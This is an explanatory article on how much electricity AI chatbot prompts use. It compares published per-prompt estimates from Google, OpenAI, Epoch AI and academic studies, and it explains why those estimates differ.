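# The environmental footprint of AI chat: how reliable per-prompt energy estimates are and what they add up to

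## What happens when a prompt is answered, and how its electricity is counted

The environmental footprint of AI chat is the electricity and water used, and the carbon emitted, in answering the messages people send to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Estimates of carbon and water mostly build on estimates of electricity, which researchers usually give per prompt, in watt-hours. A prompt (or query) means one text message to a chatbot and the one answer it produces. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) uses the same definition. A watt-hour is the electricity a one-watt device uses in an hour, or a microwave oven uses in three or four seconds. Published figures for a single prompt range from a few hundredths of a watt-hour to tens of watt-hours.

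People worry about the electricity used by AI chat mainly because of the billions of prompts involved. The campaign group Earth Day concedes in *The True Price of Every ChatGPT Prompt* that "a single query may seem insignificant", then points to the cumulative demand. People who think the concern is overblown also multiply the electricity per prompt by the number of prompts, but they start from a smaller per-prompt figure. To judge between them, we need to know what the machines do to answer a prompt and which of those machines each figure includes.

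### From the keyboard to the accelerator

A prompt travels over the internet from the user's phone or laptop to a data centre, a building full of servers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) describes the rest of the route for Gemini. The prompt arrives at the edge of Google's network, which passes it to what the paper calls an AI computer. This consists of one tray with ordinary processors and memory (the host), connected to one or more trays of accelerators. An accelerator is a specialised chip, a GPU or a TPU, that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, and it does most of a model's computation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, is rated at 700 watts, according to the research group Epoch AI. Supporting models may also run along the way, for instance to classify the prompt or route it to the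 right large model.

According to Elsworth and colleagues, moving a text prompt around inside the data centre uses a negligible amount of electricity. They did not count the electricity used by the outside network or the user's own device.

At the data centre, software splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and generates. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens. Much of the energy calculation depends on the number of tokens, mostly those in the answer.

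### Prefill and decode

A model answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in a part of memory called the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

That ordering explains why most of the energy usually goes into the answer. A language model's parameters are numbers stored in the accelerator's memory, and the chip has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. In prefill, one fetch serves all the input tokens, perhaps hundreds or thousands, so the chip's arithmetic units stay busy. In decode, the chip repeats the fetch for each token, also reads the growing cache, and does rather little arithmetic. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured that in one of a model's main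 components, the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic fell from about 95 in prefill to about 8 in decode. Prefill therefore draws a lot of power briefly, while decode draws less for much longer, and the chip spends a good part of that time waiting for memory.

The energy measurements fit this account. On a single A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, Wang and colleagues held the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the input from 16 tokens to 2,048. Energy stayed at about 440 joules, or 0.12 Wh (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). When they lengthened the answer instead, the increase in energy was almost perfectly linear, at 1.72 joules per extra token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 46 text, image and video models on newer chips, also found that decode dominates energy use in language models. In its measurements of ordinary chat, the average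 reply was 717 tokens long and took 184 joules of accelerator energy, or about 0.05 Wh.

The energy gap between the two phases depends on how the operator runs the model. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) found that one output token used about 850 times the energy of one input token on well-optimised software. That ratio probably does not apply to commercial chatbots, because they tested small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and sent them one request at a time. Commercial services use batching, which means processing many users' prompts on the same chips at once. Each fetch of the parameters then yields a token for every user in the batch, so decode uses much less energy per user. Batching saves less energy in prefill, because a long input already keeps the chip busy.

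A second set of measurements gives some idea of the effect. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, write the energy of a batch of requests as

energy = fixed part + (number of output tokens per request × energy per step)

where the fixed part covers prefill and set-up, and a step produces one more token for every request in the batch. They ran a very small model on an H200 chip with 16 requests at once, each with an input of about 4,000 tokens. Answers of 10 tokens took 1,190 joules for the whole batch, and answers of 512 tokens took 5,930. Those two numbers are enough to solve the formula. Each output token cost about 0.6 joules per user, and the fixed part about 69 joules per user, so reading the long input (plus set-up) cost as much as writing some 115 tokens. At Ruf and Detyniecki's ratio it would have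 cost as much as writing five. The models and chips differ, so the comparison is rough. For a typed question of fifty words, either ratio makes the input trivial. For a pasted report and a one-line reply, the batched measurement suggests that reading can be the larger part.

Estimates for very long inputs are less certain. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that an input of 100,000 tokens, around 200 pages, could raise a single prompt's energy use to almost 40 Wh, but noted that better algorithms might greatly reduce this. Ruf and Detyniecki's optimised set-up used 1,005 joules, or 0.28 Wh, to read 112,000 tokens. Their model had about a twelfth of the active parameters that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model it studied. If energy use grows in proportion to model size, the larger model's chips would use roughly 3.5 Wh. The 40 Wh figure therefore looks too high for a service with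 modern software, even after adding the energy used by the rest of the data centre.

### The rest of the building

In a laboratory test, *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) found that the ordinary processor and its memory added only marginally to the accelerator's energy use. Accelerators account for a smaller share in a working data centre. Chung and colleagues put it at 50 to 70% of the total power, which would raise their figure for a chat reply from 0.05 Wh to between 0.07 and 0.10 Wh if every use of power in the building were counted in proportion. The other uses include hosts, cooling, power conversion, and idle machines kept on to absorb surges in traffic or take over when others fail.

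Operators measure the last item with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, every watt-hour used by the computers requires another 0.2 Wh for cooling and other overhead. The International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI (IEA, 2026) gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites and those that ordinary companies run for themselves. A prompt that uses 0.25 Wh in the computers would therefore use about 0.28 Wh in total in an efficient building and 0.40 Wh in an inefficient one, even with the same model and answer.

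All of this is inference, the running of a finished model to answer prompts. Before that comes training, which sets the model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training models comparable to GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, as much power as about 20,000 American homes use. Per-prompt figures normally leave training out, which is partly justified because answering one more prompt adds nothing to the energy used in training. A chatbot's full footprint still has to include it. According to the IEA, however, the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively from training to inference", so per-prompt figures cover the larger part.

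### Watt-hours to terawatt-hours

A watt is a rate of energy use, like litres per minute, while a watt-hour is an amount of energy, like litres. An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses about 0.19 Wh in one second and 700 Wh in an hour.

Each unit in the table is a thousand times the one above it. Hannah Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* provides the appliance figures behind the microwave and tumble-dryer comparisons. The other comparisons assume that an American home uses 10,500 kWh a year, in line with a recent outlook from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives a slightly higher figure of 10,791 kWh for 2022.

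| Unit | In watt-hours | What it runs in a household |
|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | 1 | A microwave oven for three or four seconds |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1 thousand | A bit less than half a tumble-dryer cycle |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million | One American home for about five weeks |
| Gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 billion | About 95 American homes for a year |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion | About 95,000 American homes for a year |

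News reports about data centres usually give their power in megawatts, which measure the rate of electricity use. According to the IEA, traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 megawatts, and large AI data centres can draw more than 100. Multiplying the rate by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the amount of electricity used, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts continuously uses almost 0.9 TWh a year.

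### The multiplication

The public debate rests on one piece of arithmetic:

energy per prompt × prompts per day × 365 = energy per year

Epoch AI estimates that a typical question to ChatGPT uses 0.3 Wh, and TechSpot attributes to OpenAI a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. Multiplying the two gives 0.75 GWh a day, or about 274 GWh (0.27 TWh) a year, which is about as much as 26,000 American homes use. Ritchie cites a similar figure, a reported 0.31 TWh, for training a single large model, xAI's Grok 4.

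An analysis by the firm BestBrokers, reported in ScandAsia's *ChatGPT uses energy similar to half of Denmark’s annual electricity consumption*, assumes the same 2.5 billion prompts a day but 18.9 Wh for each. It arrives at 17.2 TWh a year, about as much electricity as Slovenia uses. The IEA assumes a deliberately high 1 Wh per prompt and 10 billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and gets roughly 3.6 TWh a year. The arithmetic is correct in all three estimates, and the sixty-fold gap between 0.27 and 17.2 TWh comes entirely from the energy assumed per prompt.

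Both the energy per prompt and the number of prompts are open to dispute. The energy per prompt varies with the model, the length of the answer, the batching and which machines the estimate includes. It also has to be a mean (total energy divided by the number of prompts), because no other kind of average gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts. A figure for a "typical" prompt may be well below the mean if a minority of prompts use far more energy than the rest. The count of 2.5 billion is one company's figure for mid-2025 and covers only one product. Prompts are also harder to count when a single request sets off a long series of calls to the model. Oviedo and colleagues would count each call as a separate query, though the user would probably count the whole request as one.

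People often argue about whether the per-prompt figure is right and whether the total is large as if these were the same question. The first is a matter of measurement, and better data from the companies could largely settle it. People could still disagree about the second even with perfect data, because 0.27 TWh is as much electricity as the homes in a small town use, but less than a thousandth of the 485 TWh that the world's data centres used in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

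## What belongs in the energy of one prompt

Measuring the energy of a prompt requires a measurement boundary, which is a list of the energy uses that count. One engineer might meter the accelerators and another the whole building, and both could measure the same prompt correctly but get figures that differ by a factor of two. Elsworth and colleagues attribute tenfold differences between published estimates for similar tasks to the lack of an agreed boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also tested different models with different amounts of batching, but the boundary is probably the easiest part to fix.

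*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., 2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting firm Watershed, divides the boundary of an estimate into two parts. The energy boundary covers equipment, such as accelerators, idle machines and cooling, and the workload boundary covers computations. Besides the main model, a chatbot may run a safety check on the prompt, a small model that decides which large model should answer, and a filter on the result. A figure that leaves out these steps will be too low even if it counts all the equipment.

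### How Google metered Gemini

Elsworth and colleagues' August 2025 study, which used data from May of that year, is the most complete measurement from inside a working chatbot. They first listed every language model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models. Google's systems tag each computing job and record which machines run it, so the team could match each model to its machines.

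They then read the power draw of those machines at the power supplies, with separate readings for the accelerators and the hosts. They also recorded how many hours each machine spent reserved for a model, and how many of those hours it sat idle. The main calculation was:

energy per prompt = (machine power × hours reserved × PUE, added up over all machines) ÷ number of user prompts

Each measurement ran for a day or longer, far longer than a prompt takes, so the few prompts that run past midnight make no visible difference.

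This method divides the electricity used for many prompts by the number of prompts, rather than tracing each one through the machines. The result therefore reflects the batching and uneven traffic of the real service, which researchers have to guess at in a laboratory test. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because the study gives neither the total electricity nor the number of prompts. It gives only the result for the median prompt, which the team found by ranking models rather than individual prompts.

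The team split the result into parts by first calculating idle energy, which is each machine's idle hours multiplied by its idle power, and the overhead for cooling and power conversion, which they worked out from the PUE. They divided the rest between accelerators and hosts according to how much power each drew. The left column below shows the average across Google's data centres, and the right column covers only the 10% that used the least energy per prompt.

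| Part of the energy | All data centres (Wh) | Most efficient 10% (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Accelerators make up 58% of the 0.24 Wh, in the middle of the 50 to 70% range that Chung and colleagues gave for data centres in general. The total is therefore about 1.7 times the accelerators' energy. This multiplier fits Google better than it fits most operators, because Google's average PUE of 1.09 keeps the overhead to 0.02 Wh. In an older building with a PUE of 1.5, the same machines would have an overhead of 0.11 Wh, and the total would be 0.33 Wh.

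Google also gives a figure of 0.10 Wh for the median prompt, to show what a narrower method would have found. Counting only the accelerators lowers the estimate from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the most efficient data centres lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose those sites to imitate a laboratory benchmark, in which the chips are always busy. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), the company's announcement, mentions only the restriction to accelerators, so a reader could easily conclude that accelerators use 0.10 Wh per prompt across Google's whole service.

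The right multiplier for correcting another accelerator-only figure depends on how busy the accelerators were during the test. It is 1.7 if they were about as busy as Google's average ones, and 2.4 if they were as busy as Google's best.

Vahdat and Dean call the 0.10 Wh figure "an optimistic scenario at best". It is still a good measurement of what accelerators use at a well-run site, but it doesn't measure the electricity the whole service needs.

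Mistakes also occur when people combine figures with different boundaries. Bistline and colleagues use Google's 0.24 Wh to derive default values of 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens for companies that want to estimate the energy use of their own AI. Their formula multiplies the result by PUE. But the 0.24 Wh already includes Google's overhead, so the formula appears to include that overhead twice. The error is only about 9% because Google's overhead is small, but it would be much larger with a figure from a less efficient operator.

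Google's figure covers only one month, and Vahdat and Dean state that no independent party has verified it. Mytton also asks, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, whether the figure includes buildings that Google rents from other operators, which may be less efficient than its own, but Google's study doesn't resolve this.

### What Google left out

Google counted the energy uses that it controls and left out outside networks, users' devices, training and data storage. That is a sensible rule for a company tracking its own efficiency. It is less helpful for estimating the total energy a prompt uses, which includes electricity that others pay for. A better test for that purpose is whether the energy use would fall if people sent fewer prompts.

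Outside networks arguably pass that test, but Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, expects them to have a negligible effect on the figure. This is easy to believe, since a 300-word answer is only about two kilobytes of text, far less than a photograph. Google also treats the energy used by the network inside its data centres as negligible, though Mytton points out that Google published no upper limit to support this.

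The user's device can use more energy than the data centre. By Ritchie's figures, a laptop uses 0.24 Wh in 17 seconds, so a minute of typing a question and reading the answer would use about 0.85 Wh, more than three times as much as the data centre. But the laptop would usually have been on anyway, so the prompt causes little of that use. Bistline and colleagues leave the device out of the AI service's footprint and assign it to the user's own electricity use. This works well for adding up totals because it avoids counting the laptop twice. A comparison between asking a chatbot and searching the web for ten minutes should include the laptop's energy use for both.

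A chatbot's total energy use should include images and video, but including them in the figure for a text prompt would make that figure useless. Ritchie cites, with some scepticism, an *MIT Technology Review* estimate of nearly 1 kWh for a five-second video from OpenAI's Sora. If the estimate is right, one clip uses as much electricity as about 4,000 median Gemini prompts.

The study covers only the Gemini app, so it also excludes the AI answers in Google Search and the models that Google sells to other companies. It starts from a list of language models, so it seems to exclude the ordinary servers that handle any web search Gemini runs while answering. Deep Research, a Gemini mode that works through many web pages and writes a long report, is included, but we can learn almost nothing about its energy use from a median. Ritchie asked Google for a separate figure, and the company didn't have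 one.

### Whether to count training

Of everything left out of the per-prompt figure, training could change it most. One more prompt doesn't add to the energy used in training, but there is a good case for giving each prompt a share. Bistline and colleagues compare a trained model to a factory, a large investment made once that then produces output for years. Standard life-cycle accounting spreads a factory's footprint over its products unless that footprint is negligible, and they find that the footprint of training a leading model is not negligible.

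Companies train new models partly because so many people use the current ones, so heavy use probably leads to more training, even though no single prompt does.

How much would training add? xAI's Grok 4 provides a rough illustration. The 0.31 TWh reported for its training comes from an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which started from 246 million hours of work by H100 accelerators, a number inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. Epoch AI assumed that each chip drew about three quarters of its maximum 700 watts, then multiplied by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for PUE. Spread over a year at 2.5 billion prompts a day, the training run comes to:

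310 billion Wh ÷ 912.5 billion prompts = 0.34 Wh per prompt

That would more than double Google's 0.24 Wh. However, the calculation combines xAI's training of Grok 4 with ChatGPT's reported traffic of 2.5 billion prompts a day, so it gives a sense of scale rather than an estimate for either chatbot. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. The share would fall to 0.17 Wh if the model stayed in use for two years, or rise to 3.4 Wh if it handled a tenth as many prompts.

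The estimate also depends on which computations count as training. The final run comes after many experiments, failed attempts and models that the company never releases. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky's July 2026 overview for Epoch AI, shows that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing costs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If energy use is proportional to cost, counting all of that research would raise the 0.34 Wh to at least 1.4 Wh. But coding tools and business software use the same models, so only part of this energy should be attributed to chat prompts.

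Small models raise another accounting problem because developers often make them by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Google makes some of its Gemini models this way. Bistline and colleagues would count the electricity used to generate those outputs toward the small model's footprint, but not the electricity used to train the large model. They compare this to recycled aluminium, which is assigned the energy used to reprocess it but not the energy of the original smelting. Under this rule, training could make up a very small share of the energy attributed to a chatbot that runs on a distilled model, although that model could not exist without the large one.

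The biggest unknown is how many tokens a model processes before its developer retires it. In an example by Bistline and colleagues, training makes up 5% of the carbon footprint of a company's AI use if the model processes a quadrillion tokens in its lifetime, and 83% if it processes ten trillion. No leading developer publishes the real number, so Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training on a separate line. This seems right, because readers can't split a combined figure into its parts. Ostrovsky's estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot has this problem, since it includes an unspecified share of the energy used to develop the model.

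### Altman's figure, and the silence since

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure for ChatGPT two months before Google published its study. In a blog post on 10 June 2025, Altman wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". The sentence was an aside in brackets, as the extract reproduced by Willison (2025) shows. (The match with the 0.34 Wh for training above is a coincidence.)

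Altman gave no boundary, model or method for the 0.34 Wh figure. Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* lists the missing details, including whether a query means one exchange or a whole conversation, which model answered it, and whether the figure covers cooling or training. The boundary alone makes a large difference. If 0.34 Wh covers everything in the data centre, ChatGPT's average is somewhat above Gemini's median. If it covers only the accelerators, Google's multiplier of 1.7 would bring the total to almost 0.6 Wh.

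Altman's 0.34 Wh is close to the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI had estimated for ChatGPT a few months earlier, and people often cite the two as confirming each other. But Ritchie suggests that Altman may simply have relied on Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI has done little to rule that out. The June 2026 version of its educational page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, omits Altman's number, and describes energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4 as not yet published. Altman's figure is best treated as a plausible statement from someone in a position to know, but one that nobody outside the company can check.

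No major chatbot company appears to have published a metered figure since August 2025. Google's 2026 sustainability page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, still compares May 2024 with May 2025, between which the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold. In August 2026, Bistline and colleagues described Google as the only leading developer to have published per-prompt figures as detailed as those in its 2025 study. Anthropic has published none, according to Skeptical Science's August 2026 article *The real energy use of agentic AI*. The French company Mistral released an assessment in July 2025, but it reported the carbon and water behind a 400-token answer, not the energy, and Ritchie couldn't tell how it had accounted for training.

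The closest thing to a new company figure comes from Microsoft. Oviedo and colleagues published a median of 0.31 Wh per query in *Joule* in 2026, with half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They modelled an efficient large-scale service rather than metering a Microsoft product. At the end of October 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still used Altman's 0.34 Wh and Google's 0.24 Wh as the companies' figures for an ordinary answer. Both figures describe models from the first half of 2025. Altman's predates GPT-5 (Fortune, 2026).

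### Prompts, conversations and tasks

A per-prompt figure divides energy use by the number of prompts, and people count different things for both. A conversation is a series of prompts in which the model can refer back to everything so far. A task is a job the user starts with a single request, which may take the model many steps. Mytton complains that even Google's study never defines "prompt" precisely.

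A conversation uses more energy than the same number of separate prompts, because the model processes the earlier messages and answers as input each time. Suppose each message is 100 tokens and each answer is 400. With the default values from Bistline and colleagues, ten unrelated prompts would use about 4.2 Wh. A ten-message conversation would have 23,500 input tokens instead of 1,000, and would use about 11.4 Wh if the model processed all of them afresh. Chatbots can avoid most of that work by keeping earlier results in the KV cache. If reusing a stored token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a new one, which is a guess based on what companies charge, the conversation would use about 4.9 Wh. With good caching, it is reasonable to treat a short conversation as the sum of its prompts. In a very long one, reusing the stored text can account for most of the energy.

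Per-prompt energy figures are unreliable for agentic tasks because one request can set off many model calls. Bistline and colleagues put the number at between 5 and more than 50. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who wrote the Skeptical Science article, reviewed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were stored text that the agent reread at each step, and only 0.4% were new output.

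The logs contain exact token counts, but Hausfather had to estimate the energy per token from published methods. The result was about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The same total works out to 150 Wh for each prompt typed, or about 12 Wh for each model call. Oviedo and colleagues count every call as a query, so they would use the per-call figure, while most users would think of the per-prompt figure.

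Hausfather's use is heavy, and other people's sessions are often much smaller. Simon Couch, a programmer, estimated in January 2026 that a median Claude Code session used around 41 Wh, while Hausfather's median was about 600 Wh. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch starts from the same difficulty, which is that a session consists of hundreds of queries, each longer than the median query. Even 41 Wh is about 170 times Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt. Multiplying Hausfather's 1,138 prompts by Google's figure gives 0.27 kWh, less than a hundredth of the low end of his range.

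## How outsiders estimate a prompt's energy, and why they disagree

Since most chatbot companies publish no metered figures, outsiders have to work from what they can see. They may know roughly how large a model is, how fast it answers, or how much electricity a similar model uses on a machine of their own. Whatever the starting point, they end up doing some version of this sum:

energy per prompt = server power × time spent on the answer ÷ number of prompts sharing the server

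Outsiders estimate a prompt's energy by multiplying a server's power draw by the time it takes to answer, dividing by the number of prompts it handles at once, and adding cooling and other overhead. Manufacturers publish how much power their servers draw, and anyone can time an answer. But only the AI company knows how many prompts its servers handle at once, and much of the disagreement between estimates comes from guesses about that number. The problem with the oldest well-known estimate was instead the answer length it assumed.

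### Ten times a Google search

For about two years the standard figure was 3 Wh per prompt, usually described as ten times the energy of a Google search. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced the comparison to a 2023 Reuters interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". In an October 2023 article in *Joule*, the researcher Alex de Vries combined this with Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search to get about 3 Wh.

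Both inputs are weak. Hennessy was talking about cost, and ten times the cost doesn't necessarily mean ten times the electricity. He had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied ChatGPT's computing power. The search figure comes from a 2009 Google blog post, long before search engines ran on the kind of model that chatbots use. Oviedo and colleagues know of no newer public figure and think the old one is probably too high for a search today. That is plausible for an ordinary search, but a results page with an AI answer might well use more. So nobody outside Google can say how a prompt now compares with a search. People still make the comparison, though. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) used the 2009 figure to conclude that a short ChatGPT prompt takes about 40% more energy than a search.

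De Vries also had a better source, a February 2023 estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and converted it into electricity. According to Epoch AI, the calculation assumed a model with 175 billion parameters running on A100 chips at maximum power, which is 800 watts per chip including its share of the server. It also assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output (about 1,500 words) per prompt. With 500 tokens of output and proportionally less input, the same calculation would give roughly 0.75 Wh.

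So 3 Wh may have been a fair figure for a very long answer on the equipment of early 2023, but journalists applied it to any prompt. Luccioni's team looked at 100 news articles from an April 2025 search for ChatGPT's energy consumption, and 53 of them gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a web search. Only five urged caution about such numbers.

### Counting the calculations

Epoch AI had already published a much lower estimate of 0.3 Wh in February 2025. It applied the same kind of calculation as SemiAnalysis, with newer inputs, to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model.

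The calculation starts by counting arithmetic operations, about two per token for each parameter the model uses. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many parameters GPT-4o has. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion, but it assumed 400 billion to avoid underestimating the energy used. It also assumed that a quarter of them are active for any one token, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters at a time. That makes 200 billion operations per token, or 100 trillion for a 500-token answer.

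An H100 accelerator can perform 989 trillion operations a second at most, so the answer would occupy it for a tenth of a second. Real chips fall far short of their maximum when they generate text. Epoch AI assumed that they reach 10% of it, which turns a tenth of a second into a full second. It put the maximum power at 1,500 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and the building, and assumed that the average is 70% of that:

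1,500 W × 0.7 × 1 second = 1,050 joules = 0.29 Wh

The 10% is the least certain number in the estimate. At 20% the result would be 0.15 Wh, and at 5% it would be 0.58 Wh. Epoch AI used prices to support its choice. Several companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta whose size is public, and competition should keep their prices close to their costs. If their H100s, rented at about $2 an hour, ran at full speed, a million tokens would cost them about 22 cents. The average price was $3.50. A company that only broke even at that price would be running its chips at about 6% of their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, which these companies normally use. That equals 13% of the slower 16-bit maximum that Epoch AI used in its own calculation. This is fairly close to the 10%, although it is based on other companies and another model.

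Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) object in *SEALing the Gap* that all calculations of this kind assume a fixed relation between arithmetic and energy. Their objection is reasonable, since chips spend much of decode waiting for memory. The 10% has to account for everything the calculation leaves out, including memory speed, batching and software quality.

Epoch AI says that other reasonable inputs could lower its result to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. It intended 500 tokens to be a high estimate of answer length, since the average answer in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 270 tokens. An answer of that length would use about 0.16 Wh.

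### Timing the answer

Outsiders can't count the parameters of a closed model, but they can measure its speed. Jegham and colleagues took the speeds of 30 models from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests public AI services, and multiplied the time per answer by the power of the hardware they believed to be behind it:

energy = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + wait for the first token) × share of server power × PUE

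One estimate for GPT-4o assumes a server with eight H100 or H200 chips and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW, working on eight prompts at once. Each prompt's share is about 0.65 kW, or 0.73 kW after applying a PUE of 1.12. A short prompt, with 100 tokens in and 300 out, uses an estimated 0.42 Wh, which implies that the answer took about two seconds.

The weak point is the assumption that a server handles eight prompts at once. The researchers defend it by noting that most services begin to answer within a second, and that earlier studies found such delays with batches of 4 to 16. In their own sensitivity test, the result falls from about 0.76 Wh with a batch of 4 to 0.24 Wh with a batch of 16. Big services may well use larger batches. Eight prompts at GPT-4o's speed add up to about 1,160 tokens a second for the whole server. Oviedo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the same kind of server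 produces about 3,660 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B, which has four times as many active parameters as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o.

A more basic difficulty is that a slow answer can point to either higher or lower energy use. The model may be large or the chips old, in which case the prompt uses more energy. Or the company may be fitting more prompts onto each chip, which slows down every user but saves energy per prompt. GPT-4o mini, for example, was slower than GPT-4o, although it is presumably much smaller, since OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for it. Jegham's team concluded that it ran on older A100 chips and gave it the same 0.42 Wh as GPT-4o. The same model ran 47% faster on Microsoft's service, which is some evidence for older chips at OpenAI. But the gap could also arise if OpenAI fitted more prompts onto each chip, and the energy per prompt would then be much lower.

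Open models offer a way to check the method, and the results are not encouraging. The method gives 1.10 Wh for a short prompt to Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25 Wh for one to Llama 3.3 70B. The two models have the same number of parameters, and the study assumed the same hardware for both, so the gap comes from how fast the services ran them. Two research groups have also measured the energy use of Llama 3.1 70B under realistic loads. Oviedo and colleagues list the results as 0.04 and 0.05 Wh, after adjusting one of them for a different number format. Those figures probably cover only the accelerators. Including the rest of the data centre might double them, but the 1.10 Wh estimate would still be about ten times higher. Part of that gap could be real if the public service ran half-empty servers, but the response time can't be used to tell.

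The same approach produced the most alarming estimate for an ordinary chatbot. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that researchers at the University of Rhode Island had estimated the energy use of GPT-5, OpenAI's new model. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* gives their estimate as an average of 18.35 Wh for a 1,000-token answer, with some answers using up to 40 Wh. The university's *Dr. Hendawi’s research spotlighted in The Guardian!* (2025) links the story to Abdeltawab Hendawi, one of Jegham's co-authors.

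This 18 Wh isn't directly comparable with the 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o, because the answer is more than three times as long. For 1,000 tokens, the method's estimate for GPT-4o is 1.2 Wh, so the GPT-5 estimate is about 15 times higher. If the lab used the same power share as for GPT-4o, 18.35 Wh corresponds to an answer time of about 90 seconds. A chatbot doesn't normally need that long to write 750 words, so GPT-5 probably spent most of the time on reasoning, the long intermediate working that some models write before they answer.

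The lab also had to guess the hardware. Tom's Hardware warns that the estimate is wrong if OpenAI was already using Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The figure might be about right for a GPT-5 answer that requires a lot of reasoning, but it is a poor estimate for the average message, since few messages take a minute and a half to answer. Tom's Hardware multiplied it by 2.5 billion prompts a day to get as much as 45 GWh a day, which assumes that every prompt requires that much reasoning.

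Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested whether response time can be used to estimate energy use. They ran two small models from the French company Mistral, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, on six types of Nvidia chip and recorded the chips' power draw. Then they sent the same 100 prompts to Mistral's own service. For the larger model, the service's time per token was close to that on the researchers' H100 and H200 chips. For the smaller model, the service was slightly slower. They concluded that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy.

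The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because Krupp and colleagues didn't measure energy use at Mistral. They estimated 100.6 Wh for the smaller model on the free service by multiplying the number of tokens the service returned, about 111,000, by the energy per token on one of their own chips. They used Mistral's response time to help choose which chip to compare with, but not in the calculation itself. They showed that two set-ups can run at similar speeds, but not that the set-ups use similar amounts of energy. They themselves note that a company can spread a model over several chips, which shortens the wait and raises the power.

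### Metering open models

A researcher who downloads an open model can avoid most of this guesswork. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that reads the power sensors on the accelerators, ordinary processors and memory, plus a whole-server reading where available, and matches the readings in time. One run therefore gives both an accelerator-only figure and a fuller one. In the paper's tests, the accelerators typically made up more than 60% of the total. Users can also choose the number of prompts per batch, from one upwards, which can affect the per-prompt figure far more than which parts of the server are measured.

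Two public projects show how much batching can change an estimate. AI Energy Score, from the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, measures models without batching. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that Chung and colleagues introduced, keeps the server about as busy as a commercial service would. Oviedo and colleagues compared the two projects' results for Llama 3.1 70B, which were 1.72 Wh from AI Energy Score and 0.04 Wh from ML.ENERGY, a difference of a factor of about 40.

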